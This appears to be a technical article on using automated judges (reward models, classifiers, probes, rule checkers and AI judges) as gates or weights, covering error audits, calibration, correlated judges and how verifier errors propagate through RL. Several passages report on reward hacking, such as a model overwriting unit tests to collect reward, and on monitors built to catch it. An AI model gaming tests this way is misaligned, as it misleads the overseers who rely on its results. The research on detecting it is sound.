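# Hard Gates and Soft Weights: How Automated AI Judgments Should Be Used in Training and Monitoring

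## Gates, weights and the places where automated judgments are used

An automated judge is any system that scores or labels a case, such as a language model's answer, a social network post or a student's essay, without a person reading it. Whoever runs the system can use its judgment as a gate, so that crossing a threshold decides the outcome alone. For example, a spam filter may delete every message above a certain score. They can also use the judgment as a weight, so that the score changes the outcome by degrees, usually together with other signals. A search engine uses much the same kind of score this way when it ranks doubtful pages a little lower.

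Every judge makes mistakes, and the same mistake can do a lot of damage in one design and almost none in the other.

### Four kinds of judge

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces a score, and it learns from comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, people ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to predict the rankings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which the probability that a person prefers response i to response j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so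 scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 12 and 11, about 73%. A score of 1.4 therefore means nothing by itself, and anyone who wants to set a threshold on a reward model's scores must first find out what they correspond to.

A classifier gives a case a score for a label, usually between 0 and 1, such as 0.62 for harassment. Most classifiers work on text or images, but some, known as probes, work on the internals of another model. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a probe on the numbers a language model computes as it writes. Their probe scores each response for reward hacking, which means collecting the reward through a loophole without doing the task.

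A rule-based checker compares a response against a standard and returns pass or fail. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes checkers that match a final answer to an answer key, run a program against tests, or enforce a constraint such as a required format. These checks take little compute and are repeatable, but their results are still sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, point out that a checker that compares character strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

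A prompted AI judge is an ordinary language model whose prompt contains grading instructions, the task and one or two responses. It writes text, from which a program extracts a number or a verdict (the first response is better, the second is better, or a tie). Wong and colleagues had a judge score responses in whole numbers from 0 to 10, which left few places to put a threshold. They could set the probe to flag 1%, 5% or 10% of honest responses, but with the judge they were limited to the rates those few thresholds produced.

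### One score, five uses

Suppose a model answers a question and a judge scores the answer's accuracy at 0.62, on a scale where 1 is best.

The simplest way to use the score is as a gate that blocks every answer below 0.7. The gate ignores how far a score is from the threshold, so it treats an answer at 0.05 the same as any other below 0.7 and lets one at 0.71 through unchanged.

When the accuracy score is used as a weight, it becomes one term in a weighted sum. Suppose accuracy counts for 50%, clarity for 30% and format for 20%, and an answer scores 0.62 for accuracy, 0.9 for clarity and 1.0 for format. The total is 0.31 + 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.78. An accuracy score of 0.72 would raise the total to 0.83, with no extra change for passing 0.7 or any other threshold.

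A veto is a gate inside a combined score, where failing one criterion sets the total to zero or to some floor. If accuracy must reach 0.7, an accuracy of 0.62 reduces the answer's total from 0.78 to 0, however clear and tidy the answer is. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, build a veto into training on rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for each prompt. They multiply the share of criteria that a response meets by the result, 0 or 1, of every criterion that guards against a known trick, so failing any of these sets the reward to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a veto because, in a plain weighted sum, good marks on optional criteria can make up for failure on an essential one. Its veto has a middle band. Any essential criterion below 0.5 sets the reward to zero, and a score from 0.5 up to 1 counts as partly met. One partly met essential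 criterion is allowed, but two set the reward to zero. An accuracy of 0.62 would therefore be allowed on its own, but not if a second essential criterion also scored 0.62.

Screening applies only in training. The trainer drops the flagged answer from the update, so the model is neither rewarded nor penalized for it. Screening still needs a threshold, but a mistake does less harm than it would with a penalty, because a good answer that is wrongly flagged is only left out.

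Routing uses the judge's confidence score to decide which cases need a second judgment. A system might pass everything above 0.8, block everything below 0.4, and send the cases in between, such as an answer at 0.62, to a person or a stronger model. This makes sense only if the score is a fair guide to how likely the judge is to be right, which someone has to check.

When crossing a threshold subtracts a fixed penalty from a summed reward, the size of the penalty determines whether it acts more like a weight or a gate. Wong and colleagues trained a model on coding problems with a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and the model could collect both by overwriting the tests. In one of their designs, a response loses a fixed amount whenever the detector's score crosses a threshold. At the lightest setting the penalty is 1.5, so a cheat that gets caught still receives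 2.0, which is more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles and fails the tests. This penalty behaves like a weight. At the heaviest setting the threshold is the same but the penalty is 6.0, which leaves the cheat with −2.5 and comes close to a gate.

### How scores train a language model

In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) produces an output, a judge scores it, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

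In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the judge is a reward model. The InstructGPT team first had people write good answers to prompts and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. It then collected rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts and trained the reward model on those. In the last stage, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm pushed GPT-3 towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started the stage. The people who supplied the rankings agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model was trained on fairly inconsistent judgments.

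Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards puts a checker in the reward model's place. The term comes from Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. The checker scores each answer, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
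3. A formula compares each score with the scores of the whole group.
4. An update makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The usual formula for step 3 is the group-relative advantage, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024):

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for one answer, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If four answers have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The answer that passed gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73. Each of the others gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The sign determines whether the update reinforces or discourages an answer, and the size determines how strongly.

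Mroueh works out the general case for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share p of the answers pass, each pass gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each fail gets −√(p/(1 − p)). So a rare pass on a hard problem gets a large positive advantage, and a rare fail on an easy one gets a large negative advantage. With three passes out of four, for example, each pass gets 0.58 and the fail gets −1.73. If the only pass on a hard problem is the checker's mistake, a wrong answer gets the largest advantage in the group. When all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

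The formula also works with graded scores, and it can treat our 0.62 quite differently from a gate. If the other answers in the group score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, the mean is 0.48, so the answer at 0.62 gets an advantage of about 1.5 and the update reinforces it. If a gate at 0.7 first converts each score to 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, all four answers fail and there is no signal.

### Names for the errors

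A false pass happens when the judge accepts something bad. A false rejection happens when it rejects or flags something good. The rate of each is a share of the cases where that mistake is possible: the false-pass rate is the share of bad cases that get through, and the false-rejection rate is the share of good cases that don't. (Youden's J, a measure that comes up later, is 1 minus both rates.)

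Precision and recall are another way to measure the same mistakes. For a judge that looks for good work, precision is the share of accepted cases that are good, and recall is the share of good cases that the judge accepts. Suppose 100 of 200 answers are correct, and a checker accepts 90 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Precision and recall are both 90%. On a harder set, where only 20 of the 200 answers are correct, the same checker accepts 18 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. Recall is still 90%, but precision falls to 50%. A designer therefore can't learn much from a precision figure without knowing the mix of cases it was measured on.

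For judges that give graded scores, it also matters whether a mistake changes the direction of the result or only its size. A direction error makes the system reinforce or pass bad work, or punish or block good work. A magnitude error gets the score wrong but leaves it on the right side of the average or threshold. Suppose the answer that scored 0.62 in the group above deserved 0.80. Both scores are above the average, so the update pushes in the right direction by the wrong amount. If the answer deserved 0.30, which is below the average, the update reinforces an answer it should have discouraged. At a gate with a threshold of 0.7, an answer that deserved 0.50 and got 0.62 would have been blocked anyway. An error of almost the same size wrongly blocks an answer that deserved 0.75 and got 0.62.

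In the research literature, "false positive" can mean either kind of mistake, depending on what the system is looking for. Gupta and Joshi and Rad and colleagues study verifiers, which look for correct answers, so they use the term for a wrong answer that earns a reward. A misconduct detector looks for cheating, so when Wong and colleagues set a threshold at a 5% false-positive rate, it flags 5 in every 100 honest responses. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which tests monitors on models that have learned to cheat at coding tasks, also uses the detector's sense and sets its thresholds at a 2% false-positive rate on legitimate passes. One of its two benchmarks had 187 of those passes, so three or four episodes determine the threshold there.

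| Term | In a paper on verifiers | In a paper on misconduct detectors |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | A wrong answer earns the reward (false pass) | The detector flags honest work (false rejection) |
| False negative | A correct answer fails (false rejection) | A cheat gets through (false pass) |
| Recall | Share of correct answers accepted | Share of cheats caught |
| Moving the threshold to raise recall | Makes the system more lenient | Makes the system stricter |

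The last row is the easiest to get wrong. Wong and colleagues recommend high recall and a high false-positive rate for their detectors, which means flagging more work and accepting that some honest work will be flagged too. Applying that advice literally to a verifier would reward more wrong answers.

### Where people use automated judgments

Judges turn up in five main places, and in each of them the designer can choose a gate, a weight or some mixture:

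- Training reward. A judge scores the policy's answers, and the scores steer the update.
- Training data. A judge picks which examples a model will learn from, or how much each one counts. DeepSeek's team built a set of about 800,000 examples for R1 by sampling answers from a nearly finished version of the model and filtering them.
- Misbehaviour detection. A detector looks for cheating or other misconduct, and a hit can cost the model reward, drop the response from training or alert a person.
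- Live content. A classifier scores a post, and the platform removes it, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a moderator.
- Grading. A judge marks a student's work, and the mark stands by itself, counts for part of the grade or goes to a teacher to confirm.

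## Measuring a judge's errors before choosing its role

An audit compares a judge's verdicts with labels from a source the designer trusts more, usually people with the time and knowledge to get them right. The audit should come before the choice between a gate and a weight, because that choice depends on which mistakes the judge makes. A judge that often rejects good work but almost never passes bad work suits different roles from an equally accurate judge that makes the opposite errors.

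### Drawing the sample

The auditor first has to define "good", because two judges can disagree without either being wrong. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and detail. When two judges picked different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges whose attribute verdicts depended heavily on which response came first. On one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, though all 19 found the same one more specific. They seem to have disagreed about how much specificity matters. If the people labelling the sample have no written standard, the audit will count differences like this as errors. But some disagreements are real errors. When judges chose different winners,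 they agreed only 66.0% of the time on which response had the more correct final answer.

The sample should come from the outputs the judge will evaluate in use. A judge can do well on one model's answers and badly on another's, even on the same questions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 4 31B judged answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On maths questions, its Youden's J (1 minus the sum of its two error rates) was 0.64 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's. On biology questions, it was 0.18 for Gemma 3's and 0.53 for Qwen's.

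That gap was enough to reverse the result. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate on biology, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates made the error larger, putting Gemma 3 behind by 21.8 points.

### Two error rates and how sure to be of them

A judge can have high accuracy and still be useless. If 90% of the answers in a sample are good, a judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time, but its false-pass rate is 100% and its J is 0. The auditor should therefore calculate separate error rates for the cases labelled good and those labelled bad.

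The share of answers that a judge passes is also a poor guide to how many are good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with a 30% false-pass rate and a 10% false-rejection rate. If half the answers are good, it passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of them. If 90% are good, it passes 84%. So the judge flatters a weak model and undersells a strong one. Anyone who knows both error rates can undo this:

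true share of good answers = (share passed − false-pass rate) / J

In the first case, that gives (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.5, which is correct. A low J is a serious problem because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator.

The error rates are themselves estimates, and on a small audit they are rough ones. Suppose the judge passes 3 of 100 bad cases. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p from n cases is

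p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 3% ± 3.3%. The lower end is below zero, which is impossible, because the formula works badly for rare events. A common repair is to add two successes and two failures before calculating, and Lee and colleagues use an adjustment of this kind. Now p is 5/104, or 4.8%, and the interval runs from 0.7% to 8.9%. The Wilson interval, a more careful method, runs from 1.0% to 8.5%.

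If a judge wrongly passes 3 of 100 bad cases, its true false-pass rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%. A gate that relies on this judge could then let through between 100 and 850 of the next 10,000 bad cases. Finding 30 false passes in 1,000 bad cases, the same observed rate, would narrow the interval to between 2.1% and 4.3%. Even a judge that makes no errors on 100 bad cases could have a false-pass rate of up to 3.6%.

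These 100 cases are all bad ones, so if one output in ten is bad, the auditor needs about 1,000 random outputs to find them. It often takes less work to look for extra bad cases on purpose. This doesn't distort the false-pass rate if the extra cases are typical of the bad outputs the judge will be used on. They can't come only from the judge's rejections, since none of those are false passes. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about 10 good and 10 bad cases first and using the results to decide where the remaining labels will help most. In one of their examples, about 200 labels, split evenly between good and bad, narrow the 95% interval for a model's corrected accuracy to a width of 10 percentage points.

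Their method assumes that the judge's two error rates are the same on the labelled sample as on the cases where the judge is used. Fiedler's biology results show that this assumption can fail when the answers come from a different model, so labelled answers from last year's model may not help much with this year's.

### What audits have found so far

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of the judges that score answers in reinforcement learning. The usual direction of error depends on the type of judge.

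Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In maths, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, where answers can be phrased in more ways, they reject 42% to 65%. Much of this error is due to the checkers' settings. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the answer key.

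Unit tests, which run a program and check its output, mostly err in the other direction, passing wrong programs because no test covers the fault. One study took a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and looked for wrong fixes that would still pass the tests. It found one for 18.4% of the tasks on the first attempt and for 28.5% after repeated attempts. These figures are the share of tasks whose tests have a known gap, not the share of wrong programs that pass. Tests written by language models can also reject correct programs. In the same study, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to close such gaps rejected the correct fix.

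AI judges lean towards accepting. The cleanest comparison comes from a study that measured both a rule checker and an AI verifier on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows these results alongside others from the review, with J calculated from each pair.

| Judge | Tested on | False passes | False rejections | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
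| AI verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Maths, with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak AI judge | Medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak AI judge | Science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

The exception is AceMath-7B-RM, which almost never passes a wrong answer but rejects nearly two in five correct ones. Its J is close to the AI verifier's, but the two would behave very differently as gates. The 2.0% may also be too low, since artificially corrupted answers could be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

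These figures are a reason to expect a certain kind of error, but they can't replace an audit. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a judge's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its family.

### Does a score of 0.8 mean 80%?

The two error rates describe a judge at one threshold. If its score will be used as a weight, or to decide which cases go to a person, the values between 0 and 1 matter as well. A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 turn out to be good, about 60% of those at 0.6, and so on. To check this, the auditor sorts the labelled cases into bins by score and plots the share of good cases in each bin against the bin's average score, which gives a calibration curve. The expected calibration error is the average gap between that share and the average score, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

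Calibration is separate from the ability to tell good from bad. If a judge scored every good answer 0.95 and every bad one 0.90, a gate at 0.92 would separate them perfectly. But if the scores were used as weights, bad answers would count almost as much as good ones, and if answers scoring above 0.8 skipped human review, every bad answer would skip it.

AI judges tend to be overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 350 difficult pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. GPT-4o picked the right answer in 49.7% of pairs, but its stated confidence was mostly between 90% and 100%, giving it a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The most accurate model, Qwen3-235B, was right 77.4% of the time and had a calibration error of about 12 points. These models are now old, but some newer ones have the same problem. *VERDI* (Qi,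 Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that three Qwen3.5 models gave higher probabilities to their wrong verdicts than to their right ones, so sending their least confident verdicts to a person would select the wrong cases for review.

Content moderation models have had the same problem. In 2024, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* reported average calibration errors of 14.4% for the best model at classifying users' prompts and 11.4% for the best at classifying responses. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes a newer model, LLaDA-Guard, with a calibration error of about 9%, but finds that some of the strongest classifiers have less reliable confidence scores. It also measures the share of all cases that a model gets wrong with over 90% confidence, which is a useful measure for gates.

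Fitting a curve that maps a judge's scores to the observed share of good cases can correct the scores, but the curve doesn't transfer well to other tasks. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) used eight tasks, fitting curves for small open judges on one task and applying them to another. With one standard method, Platt scaling, the transferred curve made the scores worse than no correction in 34% of transfers. A curve fitted on just 16 labels from the new task made them worse in 12%. With a simpler method, temperature scaling, the figures were 13% and 9%, so local labels helped less. Each task had only 40 questions, so the average results are more reliable than any single transfer.

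Recalibration can also make a gate's decisions worse if the threshold isn't reset for the new scale. When Afrin and Shihab corrected the scores with Platt scaling but left the threshold at 0.5, the share of cases above it fell from 74% to 37%, and the decisions got worse.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

A judge is sometimes used to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt (best-of-N selection). Checking such a judge by how well its scores correlate with quality across a large set of answers is common but can be badly misleading.

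Suppose the two answers to an easy prompt have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the judge scores them 0.85 and 0.90. The two answers to a hard prompt have true qualities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge scores them 0.20 and 0.30. The judge picks the worse answer both times, but the correlation between score and quality across all four answers is 0.96. The correlation is high because the judge scores answers to the easy prompt above answers to the hard one, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

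Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Each prompt had four candidate answers with reference scores for quality, and GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The overall correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but it fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick, and that answer was the best one 31.6% of the time.

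Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs from the same prompt. On a set of 7,000 pairs, asking it directly which answer was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of those pairs were very easy, which makes both improvements look larger. Direct comparison also doesn't always help. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once.

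Five other judges, tested on 500 prompts, all had a higher correlation overall than within prompts, but their within-prompt correlations varied widely. GPT-5.2 reached 0.70 within prompts and captured 69.4% of the possible gain, while Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.23 and captured 18.6%. In this data, a judge needed a within-prompt correlation of roughly 0.4 to capture half the gain. The reference scores came with the data and are only a proxy for quality, so this threshold may not hold elsewhere.

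The choice of test cases also matters. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the similar answers. An audit should therefore use close candidates if the judge will have to choose between them. The same probably applies to group-based reinforcement learning, where the advantage formula subtracts each prompt's average, though Landesberg didn't test training.

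### Random errors and patterned ones

Two judges with the same error rate can make different kinds of errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is good or bad, and systematic if it also depends on some other feature of the response, such as its length, format or language. The difference matters in training because a model can learn to produce the features that trigger systematic errors, but it can't learn to trigger random ones.

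To look for patterns in a judge's errors, the auditor groups the labelled cases by each feature that might matter and compares error rates across the groups. Gupta and Joshi report that one AI verifier, working without an answer key, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. They also report another audit, in which 38.5% of the 226,000 answers that a rule checker had rejected were correct. The checker had most often rejected these correct answers because they differed from the key in language, formatting or notation.

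The groups get small quickly. If 100 bad cases divide evenly into four groups, a group of 25 with no false passes could still have an underlying false-pass rate of about 14%. A better test for a suspected feature is to change only that feature and rerun the judge. For example, the auditor can swap the order of two responses, or rewrite a correct answer in another notation, and count how often the verdict changes.

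A judge's confidence in an answer may also depend on who appears to have written it, which is worth testing especially if the judge and the policy are the same model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in the same answer presented as the user's. In one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero for the user's version and as high as 60% for the model's own.

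An ordinary sample can miss the most dangerous patterns because the policy may not have found them yet. The audit therefore also needs deliberate probes, such as responses that contain no answer. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, larger judges weren't reliably safer against such probes. The average false-pass rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

### When several judges make the same mistakes

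If one judge is unreliable, a natural response is to take a vote among several, which works well if their mistakes are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

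For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. The number of effective votes among k judges with an average correlation of φ is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above about 2.6.

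The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made errors at the same individual rates but independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, which is too often for a system to treat a unanimous vote as near-certain.

The judges erred together even where people largely agreed. On items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. On a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, they were worth 1.99. Using one judge from each developer didn't help, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Newer models may be less alike. An auditor can check by marking each judge right or wrong on every case in the same labelled sample,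 then applying the formula.

The designer needs the audit to report the false-pass and false-rejection rates, each with an interval, a calibration curve for the outputs in question, and whether the errors are random or follow a pattern, with any pattern named. For training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end, because the rates can shift as the policy changes. Rad and colleagues advise estimating J early, since more training won't help if the judge's J is zero or less. The two error rates should still be reported separately, because Rad and colleagues found that false passes usually did more damage than false rejections at the same J.

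## How errors carry through a gate and through a weight

Once an audit has measured how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, the designer can work out the effects of those mistakes. This takes a few lines of algebra for a gate, but longer for a weight in training. With a weight, errors of direction matter a lot, but some other errors can too.

### Setting a gate's threshold

Suppose a judge gives the probability h that a message is harmful. Blocking a harmless message costs c_r (the cost of a false rejection) and passing a harmful one costs c_p (the cost of a false pass). Correct decisions cost nothing. On average, passing the message costs h × c_p and blocking it costs (1 − h) × c_r. Blocking is cheaper when h × c_p is greater than (1 − h) × c_r, which rearranges to:

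block when h > c_r / (c_r + c_p)

Suppose a wrongly blocked message costs a company $2 in staff time, and a harmful one that gets through costs $38. The threshold for blocking is 2 / (2 + 38), or 5%. A message with a 12% chance of being harmful costs 0.12 × $38 = $4.56 on average to pass and 0.88 × $2 = $1.76 to block, so the company should block it. At 3%, passing costs $1.14 and blocking costs $1.94, so the message should go through. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and would be 50% if they were equal.

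The formula takes a probability, so scores from an uncalibrated judge have to be converted with a calibration curve first. This matters most when violations are rare, because even a high score may mean a fairly low probability.

An error in the estimated chance of harm changes a gate's decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. Suppose a gate blocks messages with an estimated chance of harm above 5%. Estimating a 60% chance as 90% makes no difference, because the message is blocked either way. Estimating a 4% chance as 6% is a much smaller error, but it blocks a message that should have gone through.

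Reversals like this cost little when the threshold is calculated from the costs of passing and blocking. At a 5% chance of harm, passing and blocking both cost $1.90 on average, and at 4%, wrongly blocking the message costs only $0.40 more than passing it. A badly placed threshold costs much more. With a threshold of 50%, the company would pass a message with a 45% chance of being harmful, at an average cost of $17.10, when blocking it would cost $1.10.

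When a score is weighted, part of any error in it carries into the total, whether the score is high or low. The error's effect then depends on how the system uses the total. Reinforcement learning usually standardizes the total within its group, using the group-relative advantage.

### What standardizing does to errors

In this example, four responses to the same prompt deserve scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.224. The table gives the advantages when the judge is right and when it makes three kinds of mistake.

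| Response | Deserved score | Correct advantage | All scores 0.1 too high, or all halved | B and C swapped | D overrated at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +1.34 | +1.34 | +1.34 | +0.45 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −1.34 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.34 | +1.34 |

An error that shifts every score in the group by the same amount, or rescales them all by the same factor, has no effect on training, so a harsh judge and a generous one that differ only by a constant train the policy identically. But if the judge swaps the scores of B and C, training discourages the better response and reinforces the worse one.

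In the last column, the judge's only mistake reverses two updates. D gets the largest advantage in the group, and B, whose score is correct, falls below the new mean of 0.7. A large enough magnitude error on one response can therefore cause a direction error on another.

Standardizing also magnifies small errors when the responses are nearly equal. If all four deserve 0.50 and the judge gives them 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. An error of 0.01 produces as strong an update as a real difference in quality would. Gupta and Joshi describe Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Near-ties then cause only small updates, but rescaling the scores changes how fast the policy learns.

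So far, it seems the designer should worry mainly about errors that reverse updates. To test this, we need to know what happens when reversals occur over thousands of updates.

### Youden's J and the direction of learning

Rad and colleagues worked out the answer for a judge that gives each response 1 or 0 and errs at random. A good answer earns 1 unless the judge wrongly rejects it, so its average reward is 1 minus the false-rejection rate. A bad answer earns 1 only when the judge wrongly passes it, so its average reward is the false-pass rate. The difference between them is:

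(1 − false-rejection rate) − false-pass rate = J

This is Youden's J, the measure from the audit. Calculating the advantage involves dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, so the average good answer has an advantage J/σ higher than the average bad one.

Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are bad. Each round of training changes the odds of a bad answer in proportion to p(1 − p) × J/σ, because the comparison teaches the policy most when good and bad answers are both common. Converting the change in odds (strictly, in their logarithm) to a change in the share brings in p(1 − p) a second time:

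rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change, and its size affects only the speed. When J is above 0, the share of bad answers falls. When J is 0, the share drifts, and when J is below 0, it grows until bad answers dominate. The formula also gives no change when p is 1, because a policy that never produces a good answer has none to reinforce.

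In the MATH-500 audit, J was 0.896 for the rule checker and 0.502 for the AI verifier. Both values are well above 0, so training with either checker should improve the policy. When half the policy's answers are wrong, it should improve about 1.8 times as fast with the rule checker as with the AI verifier, according to the formula.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 problems with eight answers to each, and randomly flipped unit test results to set the error rates. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 test problems on the first attempt.

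| J | False-pass rate | False-rejection rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

As predicted, the sign of J determined whether training helped or harmed the model. Even a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs improved the model, while one with a J just below 0 left it almost unable to solve the problems.

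In the two rows at J = 0.3, false passes do more damage than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast the last bad answers disappear late in training, but on that point their formulas favour the checker with no false rejections, which did worse. The σ in the formula offers a better explanation. With about 87% of answers wrong at the start, J/σ is about 1.56 for the checker that makes only false rejections and 0.68 for the one that makes only false passes. The first passes very few answers, all of them correct, so each pass stands out from its group. The second passes 74% of all answers, which makes the correct ones hard to tell from the rest.

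Once most answers are correct, the same formula makes false rejections more harmful than false passes, because a rejected answer is rare in its group and gets a large negative advantage. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a result that fits this but seems to contradict the one above. When two small Qwen2.5 models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with controlled amounts of each error, false rejections lowered accuracy faster than false passes did. The two results may differ because a policy is more likely to get most answers right on school maths than on programming problems, though there could be other causes.

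The prediction that J affects only speed is harder to confirm. The programming runs ended after two passes through the data, so nobody knows whether the noisy runs would have caught up. In the GSM8K experiments, generating more answers per prompt quickly had diminishing returns and didn't close the gap. Many training setups also penalize the policy for drifting from its starting point, as InstructGPT's did. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, the policy then stops improving at a point that depends on J, so a noisier judge leads to a worse final model.

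### Why random reversals do so little damage

A model can still improve when a large share of its rewards are reversed, although the claim that direction errors matter most, taken literally, predicts that this should ruin training. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed every reward for a randomly chosen share of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. Training failed at 50%, where J is 0.

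Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) show in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* why reversing a whole group is less harmful than it sounds. Swapping the group's 1s and 0s flips the sign of each advantage without changing its size. If this happens to a share p of groups, the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA, or (1 − 2p)A. When p is 40%, the average is 0.2A. The updates still point in the right direction on average, and the reversed ones have no common pattern for the policy to learn.

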